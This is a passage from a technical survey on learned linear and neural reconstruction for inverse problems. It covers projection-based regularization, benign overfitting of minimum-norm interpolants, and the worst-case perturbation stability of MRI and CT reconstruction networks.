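Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, keep the channels of A and learn only one multiplier for each. The multiplier that minimizes the mean squared error is τΠ/(Πτ² + Δ), where Π is the mean square of the signal's coefficient in that channel and Δ is that of the noise. This is Tikhonov's method with a separate penalty Δ/Π for each channel, so the training signals determine how strongly to damp each one. They also prove that adversarial training, which uses the most damaging disturbances, is a convergent regularization method, meaning that its error vanishes as the noise does if the strength of the regularization follows the noise level.

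### The number of training pairs as a regularization parameter

An exact fit can itself act as a regularization if the training set is small. Aspri, Korolev and Scherzer (2019), in *Data driven regularization by projection*, studied the case where A is unknown, the training pairs are noiseless, and A has an inverse that is not continuous. Their learned map first projects a new measurement onto the span of the training measurements and then applies A⁻¹. This requires no knowledge of A, because A⁻¹ turns each training measurement into its training signal. Since A⁻¹Y = X and the projection is YY†, the map is

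A⁻¹YY† = XY†.

For a new signal x with test noise e, the error is

x − XY†(Ax + e) = A⁻¹(I − YY†)Ax − XY†e.

The first term comes from the part of the new measurement that the training measurements do not cover, and the second is amplified noise. Adding a noiseless pair raises the noise gain or leaves it unchanged, because the map for n pairs is equivalent to projecting the measurement and then applying the map for n + 1 pairs. As pairs are added, the first term normally shrinks and the second grows, so the number of pairs plays the role that α plays in Tikhonov's method.

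Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 1, 0.1 and 0.01, let the training signals lie along the three axes in that order, and let σ² = 10⁻⁶. The table gives the expected squared error for the signal (1, 0.1, 0.01).

| Training pairs | Error from missing coordinates | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0101 | 0.000001 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.000101 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.010101 | 0.0101 |

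Adding the third pair makes the map exact for every signal but makes the error fifty times larger. The third coordinate has size 0.01, and its measurement is 0.0001, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. Recovering the coordinate exactly means multiplying the measurement by 100, which multiplies the noise by 100 too. A Wiener filter tuned to signals of these magnitudes keeps all three coordinates but multiplies the third measurement by about 1 instead of 100. The filter's error is also 0.0002, so stopping at two pairs does almost as well.

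This works because the training signals are in a convenient order. If the only training signal lay along the third axis, the error would be about 1.02. Aspri and colleagues note that training signals generally have no relation to the channels of A, which makes it hard to claim the method is optimal.

### Seidman's counterexample

A poor choice of training signals can cause a lasting error even without noise. Seidman (1980), in *Nonconvergence results for the application of least-squares estimation to Ill-posed problems*, considered least-squares solutions in growing subspaces that eventually approximate every signal. These solutions need not converge to the true signal if the inverse of A is not continuous.

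Aspri and colleagues work through an example of Seidman's with infinitely many coordinates. The first measurement is x₁, and for i > 1 the i-th measurement is aᵢxᵢ + x₁/i, where aᵢ is 1/i for odd i and i^(−5/2) for even i. The training signals lie along the axes and the true signal is (1, 1/2, 1/3, …). With n training pairs, all the measurements have to be fitted using only the first n coordinates. The missing coordinates still contribute to the later measurements, and the best fit accounts for part of that contribution by overestimating x₁ by about 1/(4n²).

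That error is tiny, but the fit must cancel its effect on measurements 2 to n. For even k, this shifts coordinate k by k^(3/2) times the error in x₁. These shifts grow with k just fast enough to offset the shrinking error in x₁. As more pairs are added, the total error levels off at a length of about 0.09, for a signal of length 1.28.

The failure can be much worse. Spies and Temperini prove in *Arbitrary Divergence Speed of the Least-Squares Method* that for any nonzero measurement and any chosen rate of growth, there are a forward operator and a sequence of subspaces for which the error grows at least that fast. These constructions are designed to fail and need infinitely many dimensions, so they do not contradict exact recovery of signals from a finite-dimensional subspace. But a finite problem with very small singular values can behave the same way over a long range of n.

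A related method, due to Natterer, always converges for noiseless measurements. It projects the equation on the measurement side and then takes the solution with the smallest norm. But it requires Aᵀ applied to the training measurements, which ordinary training pairs do not include.

### What convergence requires

Aspri and colleagues trace Seidman's failure to the slow decay of the signal's coordinates, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. They prove that XY† converges for noiseless measurements under three conditions, given training signals that can together approximate every signal:

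- In each new direction that a training measurement adds, the new signal's measurement is at most a constant multiple of that training measurement's own component.
- The parts of the training signals that lie outside the span of their predecessors have lengths with a finite sum.
- When earlier training measurements approximate a later one, after the training signals have been made perpendicular and of unit length, the coefficients stay bounded.

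Roughly, the first two conditions require that the new signal resemble the training signals and that the training signals increasingly resemble one another. The third also involves A and is hard to check.

With noise of length at most ε, the number of pairs must grow as ε shrinks, but slowly enough that ε times the operator norm of XY† still goes to zero. Aspri and colleagues state this second requirement in terms of the diagonal of the triangular matrix produced by orthogonalizing the training measurements. Their proof equates the norm of that matrix's inverse with the reciprocal of the smallest diagonal entry, which is only a lower bound. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 1) has only ones on its diagonal, but its inverse can lengthen a vector tenfold. Hanke and Scherzer (2025), in *Addendum on data driven regularization by projection*, use the operator norm of XY† itself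 in their error estimate. This norm is the reciprocal of the smallest singular value of A on the span of the training signals, and is the safer quantity to check.

Hanke and Scherzer also allow noisy training measurements. They first estimate the forward matrix as YX† and then take its pseudoinverse. With noiseless pairs and a one-to-one A, this gives XY† again, but with noisy pairs the two maps generally differ. Their estimate of A can be very poor if some training signals are nearly linear combinations of others, because YX† then divides the noise by the small differences between the signals and those combinations.

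### Ten thousand faces

Aspri and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 100 by 100 pixels, with simulated X-ray measurements at 70 angles. Without noise, reconstructions of new faces stayed stable up to about 7,000 training pairs and then broke down. The photographs share a white border, which leaves only about 7,800 independent pixels, so the last training images add almost nothing new. The reconstructions probably broke down because the calculation then divides by numbers close to zero.

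With 1% noise in the new measurements, the relative error was smallest, about 7%, at roughly 2,000 pairs. At 5,000 pairs, oscillations dominated the images. At each of the four noise levels tested, the error fell and then rose sharply as the number of pairs grew, and the best number of pairs was lower when the noise was stronger. The theory's first two conditions for convergence appeared to hold for the faces, but the check of the third was inconclusive because it required inverting a badly conditioned matrix.

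Behrens and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they varied the dimension of the reconstruction directly. For simulated signals from a 200-dimensional subspace, using exactly 200 dimensions gave smaller errors than using more, and above a certain noise level, using fewer than 200 was better still. For the handwritten digits, which lie only near a subspace, using every dimension was best when the noise was very low.

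Discarding training pairs to control noise wastes data, and Aspri and colleagues also tried keeping them all and adding a penalty. They used the pairs to learn how A acts on the span of the training images, then looked for an image that fitted the measurements and had few abrupt jumps in brightness. On one test face with 1% noise, the relative error fell from 7.8% with 1,000 pairs to 5.3% with 2,000 and 3.0% with 9,000, the same error as when A is fully known. The penalized method requires solving an optimization problem for every new image, whereas XY† needs only one matrix-vector multiplication.

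## 1989 to 2026: when an exact fit to noisy training signals does little harm

The training images in the face experiment were exact, but reference signals usually contain errors, or label noise. With a single training pair, an interpolant reproduces the whole error, as in the earlier example. With many pairs, the harm from label noise can range from almost none to unlimited, depending mainly on how the training measurements are distributed. This discussion assumes that the measurements are exact.

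### One regression for each signal entry

Suppose X = W*Y + E, where W* is the true linear map and the entries of E are independent errors with mean zero and variance v. Row i of the equation WY = X contains only row i of W. Finding that row's m weights, which turn each training measurement into entry i of its signal, is an ordinary linear regression with m inputs and n samples. By the same row-by-row argument as before, each row of XY† is the shortest exact solution to its regression. Statisticians call this the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolant, where the ℓ2 norm is ordinary length. *Transfer Learning with Kernel Methods* uses the same formula for regression with several outputs.

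Let C be the covariance matrix of the measurements, which have mean zero. The expected squared error of XY† on a new measurement, beyond the error of W* itself, is

‖W*(I − YY†)C^(1/2)‖² + dv‖Y†C^(1/2)‖².

The first term comes from measurement directions that the training data do not cover. The second comes from label noise and contributes the same amount, v‖Y†C^(1/2)‖², to every signal entry, because all d regressions share the same inputs. Results about single-output regression therefore carry over directly.

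### The peak of 1989 and its return

Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989), in *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, investigated why the pseudoinverse could fit its training examples very well and still classify new ones badly. They related the problem to the spread of the eigenvalues of the training inputs' covariance matrix. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, point to another experiment that Vallet's group published that year, in which the error peaked when the number of samples equalled the number of inputs and was lower with fewer or more samples. In 1990 Opper and colleagues proved that, for certain large models, the pseudoinverse improves as soon as one moves away from the peak.

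At about the same time, Krogh and Hertz, in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, used gradient descent to train a linear unit with m inputs to imitate another one. Without noise, the error was proportional to 1 − n/m and vanished once n exceeded m. They then added noise to the training steps rather than the outputs. For n > m, their formula gives an extra error proportional to m/(n − m), which grows without limit as n falls towards m. They also found that if the weights start at random values instead of zero, their off-subspace component, the part perpendicular to the training inputs, never changes and adds to the error. Weight decay removes this component.

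Both results depend on the small singular values of Y. When n is close to m, a random Y usually has some singular values close to zero, and the pseudoinverse divides the noise by them.

The peak became widely known only when Belkin, Hsu and colleagues found it in larger models and named the curve double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits by minimum-norm regression on random features, which are fixed random functions of the image. As they added features, the test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the predictions were useless, and finally fell below its earlier minimum. The norm of the weights also peaked at 10,000 features.

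Their explanation is that extra features allow more exact fits, so the smallest norm among them is lower. With ten data points on a line, going from 40 features to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm from about 695 to 159 and made the fitted curve smoother. Belkin and colleagues saw similar curves for random forests and two-layer neural networks.

In an inverse problem, the device fixes m, while the number of training pairs usually varies. As that number approaches the peak, adding more pairs makes the map worse. The size of this effect depends on the distribution of the measurements and is easiest to calculate when they are uncorrelated.

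### The formula for uncorrelated measurements

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated the error when m and n are both large and have a fixed ratio γ = m/n. Let the measurements be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let r² be the squared length of the true weights for one signal entry. The excess error of that entry tends to

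vγ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + v/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

For γ < 1 there are more pairs than measurements, so no exact fit to noisy signals exists, and XY† is the least-squares fit. The table uses v = 1 and r² = 4, so a map that always returns zero has an error of 4. The last column shows the error of ridge regression with the best possible penalty. Ridge regression is the statistician's name for Tikhonov's penalty on the weights.

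| m/n | Uncovered directions | Label noise | Total for XY† | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.36 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 0.11 | 3.71 | 3.69 |

With m = 100, the error more than triples as the number of training pairs rises from 50 to 91, but with 200 pairs it is a third of its value at 50. A well-chosen penalty removes the peak. The two models in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) show the same pattern, with an error that is infinite around m = n and falls again beyond it.

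The second descent looks less favorable in the table than in the digit experiment. At m/n = 10 the noise does little harm, but the map has learned very little, because the training measurements cover only a tenth of the directions and XY† returns zero for the rest. So for uncorrelated measurements, an exact fit to noisy signals is never close to the best possible prediction.

For γ < 1, the formula also holds when the measurements are correlated. For the fastMRI knee collection at four-fold acceleration, m/n is about 0.74 if each coefficient counts as one measurement. Label noise independent of the measurements would then add 2.8 times its variance to the error of every pixel. At eight-fold acceleration, the factor would be 0.58. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula assumes independent pairs, and many images in the collection are neighbouring slices of the same knee.

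For noiseless measurements of signals in an s-dimensional subspace, s replaces m in the formula. With s = 5, as in the experiment of Laus and colleagues, and 1,000 pairs with noisy signals, the factor is 5/995, or about 0.5%. No exact fit exists here, and XY† averages the noise away. More surprisingly, an exact fit can also do almost no harm, but only if the measurements vary in far more than n directions.

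### The theorem of Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out which covariance matrices C allow this. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of C, which are the variances of the measurements along perpendicular directions. After removing the k strongest directions, they measure the size of the remainder with two effective ranks:

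r_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)/μ_{k+1},

R_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)²/(μ²_{k+1} + μ²_{k+2} + …).

If p directions remain and have equal variances, the effective ranks r_k and R_k both equal p. Unequal variances make both smaller, and R_k always lies between r_k and r_k². The split index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. It separates a few strong directions from a remainder whose effective rank r_k exceeds the number of training pairs, n.

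The theorem assumes that the measurements are a linear transformation of independent variables whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and that the noise has mean zero whatever the measurement. Let w be the true weights for one signal entry, and let the noise be Gaussian. If k* is at least a certain fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant times v. Otherwise, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error is at most

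c‖w‖²μ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) v (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

provided that log(1/δ) is less than n/c. The expected excess error is also at least (v/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}), so up to constants the noise term is exact. The constants depend only on the tails of the measurements.

Overfitting is benign if the excess error vanishes as n grows, tempered if it stays finite but nonzero, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. With the largest variance scaled to 1, Bartlett and colleagues call a sequence of covariance matrices benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R_{k*} all go to zero. The next table lists these quantities for 1,000 training pairs, assuming a moderate b.

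| Variances of the measurements | k* | k*/n + n/R_{k*} | r₀/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten equal to 1, a million equal to 0.00001 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| a million equal to 1 | 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … | more than 1,000 | no small bound | 0.0016 |

The first covariance satisfies all the conditions, and label noise adds only about 1% of its own variance to the error. With a million equal variances, the noise is also harmless, but the estimator loses the signal, as at the bottom of the previous table. The third covariance fails because its variances decrease too fast. Its effective rank r_k is only about k, so it does not reach bn until k exceeds n. The general formula of Hastie and colleagues gives a noise error of about v in this case, so the overfitting is tempered.

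### Where the noise goes

Splitting Y into a strong part Yₛ, along the ten strong directions, and a weak part shows why the first covariance works. The matrix YᵀY, which contains the inner products between training measurements, is the sum of the inner-product matrices of the two parts. The weak part of each training measurement has a squared length of about S = 10, the sum of the million small variances. The weak parts of two different measurements have an inner product of about 0.01, because a million small terms of random sign mostly cancel. The weak contribution to YᵀY is therefore close to S times the identity matrix.

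Since XY† = X(YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀ when the training measurements are linearly independent, its action on the strong directions is approximately

X(YₛᵀYₛ + SI)⁻¹Yₛᵀ = XYₛᵀ(YₛYₛᵀ + SI)⁻¹.

This is the formula for the learned Wiener filter, with S in place of nσ². In the strong directions, the interpolant is therefore a fit with an implicit penalty, and it does not reproduce the noise there. It uses the weak directions to fit what remains of the training signals. The map stores the noise of each training pair as weights along the weak part of that pair's measurement. The weak part of a new measurement is nearly perpendicular to all of these, so almost none of the stored noise enters the new estimate.

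The two parts of the noise term follow from this. Estimating each of the k* strong directions from n noisy samples adds an error of about v/n, for a total of about vk*/n. The noise stored in the weak directions adds about vn/R_{k*}.

The stored noise still adds to the noise gain. In the example, it gives each row of the map a squared length of about nv/S = 100v. If the new measurements contain noise of variance σ² that the training measurements lacked, the error grows by 100vσ² per signal entry. With σ² = 0.001, the increase is 0.1v, about ten times the 0.011v expected from the theorem, and a disturbance chosen to do damage could increase the error much more. An overfit that is benign for measurements like those in the training data can therefore be harmful for noisier ones.

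### How common are benign covariances?

The list of variances has to be long and flat, but its sum has to be small compared with n. In infinitely many dimensions with a fixed covariance, these two requirements nearly contradict each other. Bartlett and colleagues proved that variances of the form k^(−α)(log(k + 1))^(−β) are benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. For β = 2, k*/n and n/R_{k*} both shrink roughly like 1/log n, so going from a thousand training pairs to a million only halves the noise error.

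Overfitting can be benign under much broader conditions in finite dimensions. Suppose the variances fall exponentially, as they do for signals close to a low-dimensional subspace, and a small constant ε is added to each. Overfitting is then benign if m is much larger than n and the total added variance εm is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. The constant corresponds to a uniform background of weak variation, such as measurement noise, although in an inverse problem that noise also changes the relation the map must learn.

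The condition that m be much larger than n is hard to meet when training sets are large. It fails for the fastMRI knee collection at either acceleration. The theorem is more relevant to small training sets with many measurements per signal.

### How much of the signal survives

The theorem's first term, the signal term, is much looser than the noise term. In the benign example, √(r₀/n) is 0.14, so the bound allows an error of about 14% of ‖w‖², before constants. But the effective penalty S = 10 shrinks the weights by only about 1% in the strong directions, where YₛYₛᵀ is about 1,000. If the true weights lie in those directions, the error is about 0.0001‖w‖².

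In *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression* (2020), Tsigler and Bartlett proved bounds that capture this. Their bounds also allow an explicit ridge penalty, which adds to S. If S is already too large, the best explicit penalty is negative. Suppose that the true weights in the example have a squared length of 1,000v. Shrinkage then adds about 0.1v to the error, far more than the noise does. A penalty of −5 halves the shrinkage and lowers the total error from about 0.11v to 0.04v. XY† can therefore regularize too much as well as too little.

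*Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the conditions now known to be necessary and sufficient for the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolant to overfit benignly. Besides k*/n and n/R_{k*}, two quantities must vanish: S/n times the squared length of the true weights in the strong directions, and the part of the signal that depends on the weak directions. The second must vanish because the interpolant uses the weak directions to fit noise and learns almost nothing about the signal there. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) says that the theory is most complete for linear regression, and that even linear classification is much less well understood.

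### Errors that are not random

Errors in reference signals are often systematic. If a scanner makes every reference image 5% too bright, the label error is a linear function of the measurements. XY† then produces images that are also 5% too bright, with the same mean squared error as the references. In the benign example, random errors of the same size would have added only about 1% as much mean squared error.

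Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the Robustness of the Minimum ℓ2 Interpolator*, bounded the interpolator's excess error for Gaussian measurements with a suitable covariance, without assuming anything about the noise. The excess error is at most a constant times the larger of the average squared label error and a term for the unlearned signal. This guarantee is weaker than benign overfitting because the error need not vanish, but it covers label errors that an adversary picks after seeing the measurements. Random noise does less harm because most of it lies outside the few patterns that the strong directions can express.

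If the true relation between measurements and signals is not linear, W* is only the best linear approximation, and its residual behaves like label noise that depends on the measurement. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that the gap between XY† and the best linear map then generally stays above a positive constant, even with a textbook benign covariance. The relation is exactly linear for noiseless measurements of signals in a subspace on which A is one-to-one, but this is not guaranteed for real images.

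### A better interpolant, for those who know more

Oravkin and Rebeschini (2021), in *On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression*, object to choosing the interpolant by minimum norm. They looked for the best response-linear interpolant, meaning a map that fits the training pairs exactly and, for given measurements Y, depends linearly on the training signals X. The minimum-norm interpolant XY† belongs to this class, but they found cases where its error is larger than the best one's by an arbitrarily large factor.

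The best one has a simple construction. Let W_B be the response-linear map with the smallest expected error when it does not have to interpolate. The optimal interpolant is

W = W_B + (X − W_B Y)(C^(−1/2)Y)†C^(−1/2).

The second term fits the residual from W_B while changing predictions as little as possible. It has the same form as the earlier solution for correlated test noise, with the measurement covariance replacing the noise covariance.

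The two rules can give very different errors. In an extreme example, a single training pair has ten independent Gaussian measurements, one with standard deviation 1 and nine with standard deviation 0.01. XY† fits the label noise almost entirely with the strong measurement. When that measurement is close to zero in the training pair, its weight becomes very large, and these cases raise the expected noise error to about 22v. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation before fitting spreads the noise over all ten and reduces the expected error to v/8. As the standard deviation of the weak measurements approaches zero, the expected error of XY† grows without limit, while the error after rescaling stays at v/8.

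Computing the optimal interpolant requires the covariance of the measurements, the signal-to-noise ratio, and the covariance of the true weights, which are treated as random. The measurement covariance can be estimated from measurements without known signals. When the true weights have no preferred direction, Oravkin and Rebeschini found in experiments that training data alone were enough to come close to the optimum. If the measurements are also uncorrelated and have equal variances, the optimal interpolant is XY†.

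The objection has limited force for reconstruction, because anyone who knows all this can use W_B, which is at least as accurate and does not fit the noise. It matters more for judging a trained network, because a network that fits noisy training signals exactly can still be much more accurate than XY†. The accuracy of XY† is therefore not an upper limit for exact fits.

### Other norms and other distributions

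One reason to study the ℓ2 norm is that gradient descent on a single weight vector, started at zero with small enough steps, ends at the minimum-ℓ2-norm interpolant. Hastie and colleagues give a short proof, based on the fact that every step is a combination of training inputs, so the weights stay in the span of those inputs. Other training methods can select a different interpolant. In *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) note that the widely used method Adam selects, in various settings, the interpolant with the smallest ℓ∞ norm (the size of the largest weight).

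The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the weights' absolute values. When p is not 2, the interpolant that minimizes this norm usually has no explicit formula, and until recently nearly all results assumed Gaussian inputs. Kur and Bizeul (2026), in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*, proved sharp bounds for other distributions when p is between slightly more than 1 and 2. Barzilai and Shamir proved that overfitting can be benign for every p above 1, including ∞, if the inputs are independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Adamczak and colleagues cover all finite p above 1 under three sets of assumptions, one of which requires only mild bounds on the inputs' moments.

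For K strong inputs and N weak ones of variance μ, the condition of Barzilai and Shamir is roughly

μN^(2/q) K^(max{2/p − 1, 0}) ≪ n ≪ N^(min{2/q, 1}), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For p = 2 it reduces to μN ≪ n ≪ N, which matches the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. The example with ten strong and a million weak directions satisfies this, since 10 ≪ 1,000 ≪ 1,000,000. With a training method that minimizes the ℓ∞ norm, the same data fail the condition because the left-hand side becomes ten million. The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so using all million weak inputs barely increases it. This interpolant therefore fits even the true signal with the weak inputs and learns almost nothing about the strong ones.

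The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, favours solutions with few nonzero weights. With Gaussian inputs and a true solution that has few nonzero weights, the error is about v/log(m/n), a rate that Kur and Pathak (2026) derived by a new geometric route in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. Even a thousand times as many inputs as samples leaves an error of about 0.14v. Barzilai and Shamir showed that this result depends on the Gaussian assumption. If each input takes only two values, equally often, and there are more than 2n·2ⁿ inputs, suitable noise produces an error of at least (v log n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. When every pattern of signs occurs among the inputs, the ℓ1 norm needed to fit a leftover error depends only on that error's largest entry. The rule therefore minimizes the largest training error in the strong directions instead of the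 average, and a few extreme errors can dominate the result. The example rules out a general theorem for the ℓ1 norm, although no real device takes that many measurements.

These results carry over to an inverse map when the norm adds up powers of the individual entries, because each row can then still be solved for separately. The operator and nuclear norms do not allow this, but the earlier result that XY† minimizes both also holds for noisy training signals.

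## From 2020: trained reconstruction networks and small changes to their measurements

An interpolant can predict well on ordinary measurements and still amplify a small disturbance in new ones, because its off-subspace component does not affect the training error. The training error similarly leaves part of a trained network's behavior unconstrained. Around 2020, two groups tested how trained networks react to small changes in their measurements by searching for worst-case (adversarial) perturbations, the small changes that damage the output most.

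### Six published networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six networks for MRI and X-ray tomography (CT). A journal version followed in 2020. For a network f and an image x, their algorithm started from a random change r to the image and adjusted it in small steps to increase

½‖f(Ax + Ar) − x‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖².

The first term measures the damage to the reconstruction, and the second keeps r small. They also added small details to the images, such as letters and playing-card symbols, and gave the networks more measurements than they had in training.

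| Network | Scan | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% of coefficients | severe damage | visible | not possible |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | severe damage | visible | better images |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15%, 15 coils | severe damage | partly blurred | no improvement |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | not reported | badly blurred | worse images |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | moderate damage | not reported | worse images |
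| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | not reported | lost | worse images |

The perturbations for Deep MRI were almost invisible in the image. The smallest of them produced a wrong image that still looked anatomically plausible, so a doctor might not notice the error. With AUTOMAP, a small heart shape in the image faded from the reconstruction as the perturbation grew. A classical method based on sparsity still worked under the same perturbations. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable methods even for problems that have stable solutions, but they left open how often such perturbations occur in practice.

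### More than 25 networks and a classical method under the same attack

Antun and colleagues had searched for bad perturbations only for the networks, not for the classical method. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimization, searching for bad perturbations for both. From all images that fit the measurements to within the noise level, total-variation minimization picks the one with the smallest sum of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. For images with few jumps in brightness, its error is provably at most a constant times the noise.

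| Signals | Entries d | Measurements m | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant signals, random A | 256 | 100 | 200,000 |
| Handwritten digits, random A | 784 | 300 | 60,000 |
| Ellipses, Fourier coefficients | 65,536 | 10,941 | 25,000 |
| Ellipses, X-ray measurements | 65,536 | 21,780 | 25,000 |
| fastMRI knee images, Fourier coefficients | 102,400 | 17,178 | about 17,000 |

For each perturbation length, the search started from several random points, maximized the reconstruction error from each, and kept the largest error it found. It can miss the true maximum, so it gives only a lower bound on the largest possible error.

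In every test, some networks were at least as robust to worst-case noise as total-variation minimization, even though Genzel and colleagues tuned that method to each noise level. Under moderate or strong random noise, the networks were more accurate. The networks' images of the ellipses showed almost no visible errors until the perturbation reached about 3% of the norm of the Fourier measurements, or 1% for X-ray measurements. Stronger perturbations made false ellipses appear.

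When Genzel and colleagues gave total-variation minimization the measurements they had perturbed for one network, it produced the same false ellipses as the network. Perturbations designed for total-variation minimization did not harm the networks. These results suggest a way to distinguish two causes of damage. If a perturbation resembles the measurements of a plausible signal, any accurate method will tend to reconstruct that signal. If it lies in a direction that no plausible signal produces, XY† ignores it, and another linear map responds to it only through that map's off-subspace component. The false ellipses fit the first case, while the artefacts that Antun and colleagues found fit the second better because the classical method did not reproduce them. The analogy with a matrix is loose for nonlinear networks, however.

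### Training on noiseless data

Genzel and colleagues had added fresh random noise to the training measurements at every pass through the data, a technique called jittering. To test its effect, they trained one network for the digits both with and without it. Without jittering, the error grew very rapidly once the norm of the worst-case perturbation reached about 15% of the norm of the measurements.

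Genzel and colleagues compare noiseless training to an "inverse crime", the practice of testing a method on exact simulated measurements, where an unstable method can look perfect. Real scans can have the same problem. The fastMRI reference images and accelerated measurements share the same noise, so they fit the noiseless model Y = AX exactly. Genzel and colleagues therefore suggest adding simulated noise to real measurements too.

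The linear case shows why training with fresh noise can help. By Bishop's equivalence, the added noise penalizes the noise gain, as weight decay does, and so removes the off-subspace component. But noiseless training can't explain every failure Antun and colleagues found. Genzel and colleagues believed the earlier networks had been trained without noise, yet AUTOMAP was trained on measurements with added noise and was still unstable.

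### The smallest possible worst-case error

For a linear map W, one can calculate the worst case directly. A perturbation e changes the output by We, so the largest change from a perturbation of length ε is ε times the operator norm of W.

Suppose W is exact on the signal subspace, so that WAR = R, and let σ_min(AR) be the smallest singular value of AR. Some vector v of length 1 satisfies ‖ARv‖ = σ_min(AR). Since W maps ARv to Rv, which has length 1, it scales the length of ARv by 1/σ_min(AR). The operator norm of any exact map is therefore at least 1/σ_min(AR). With noiseless training signals that fill the subspace, XY† = R(AR)† has norm exactly 1/σ_min(AR). Other exact maps can have the same norm, as the second interpolant did in the example with three coordinates.

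Inexact and nonlinear maps can't improve on this worst case either, if the signal can lie anywhere in the subspace. Take two signals that differ by 2ε/σ_min(AR) along Rv. Their measurements differ by 2ε, so a perturbation of length ε can move either measurement to the point halfway between them. A reconstruction method gives one output for that point, which is at least ε/σ_min(AR) from one of the two signals.

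The worst-case error is therefore large whenever A maps some unit-length signal in the subspace to a measurement close to zero. In the earlier example, where A was diagonal with entries 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the signal (0, 0, 1) produces the measurement (0, 0, 0.01). The zero signal produces the same measurement when a perturbation of length 0.01 is added, so a map that recovers (0, 0, 1) correctly must also output (0, 0, 1) in this case, although the true signal is zero.

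In single-coil MRI with the usual scaling, every singular value of A is 1. A nearly invisible signal is therefore built almost entirely from skipped wave patterns, so the sampling pattern determines which signals are nearly invisible. Genzel and colleagues saw this effect in the knee scans. Their main test kept about 17% of the coefficients, along lines through the centre of the Fourier plane. The standard fastMRI pattern keeps about 23%, along parallel lines. Both the network and total-variation minimization were more vulnerable with this pattern and produced line-shaped artefacts, so measuring more coefficients does not guarantee more stability.

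### A trade-off that also holds for networks

Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2025), in *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, proved a trade-off between accuracy and stability for any continuous reconstruction method, including a neural network. They assume at least as many measurements as signal entries, as in removing blur from a photograph. Let η be the method's largest error on noiseless measurements. If a perturbation e turns the measurements of x into those of another possible signal x′, the output must be within η of x′. Its distance from x is then at least

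‖x′ − x‖ − η = ‖A†e‖ − η.

They call a method stable up to size ε if such perturbations never raise its error above η + ‖e‖. If every signal is possible and the smallest singular value τ of A is below 1, no method can be stable beyond size 2ητ/(1 − τ). For τ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, this limit is about 0.002, and halving η halves it. The proof uses only two signals with similar measurements, so it also works for signals in a subspace when m is smaller than d, with σ_min(AR) in place of τ.

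The theorem limits what any training method can achieve, but a badly trained network can be much less stable than the limit allows. Evangelista and colleagues propose two ways to trade some accuracy for stability. The first is to train the network on images from a regularized classical method instead of the true images. The second is to apply a stabilizing step to the measurements before they enter the network. In their deblurring experiments, the second method worked well at high noise levels.

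### Why random noise does less damage

A large gap between the errors from random and worst-case noise does not by itself mean that a method is unstable. If A preserves lengths on the signal subspace, XY† turns a worst-case perturbation of length ε into an error of length ε. Random noise of the same typical length has variance ε²/m in each measurement, and the noise gain is s, so the expected squared error is ε²s/m. With m = 100 and s = 5, the typical error is about 0.22ε. Genzel and colleagues found a gap for both the networks and total-variation minimization, of similar size in each.

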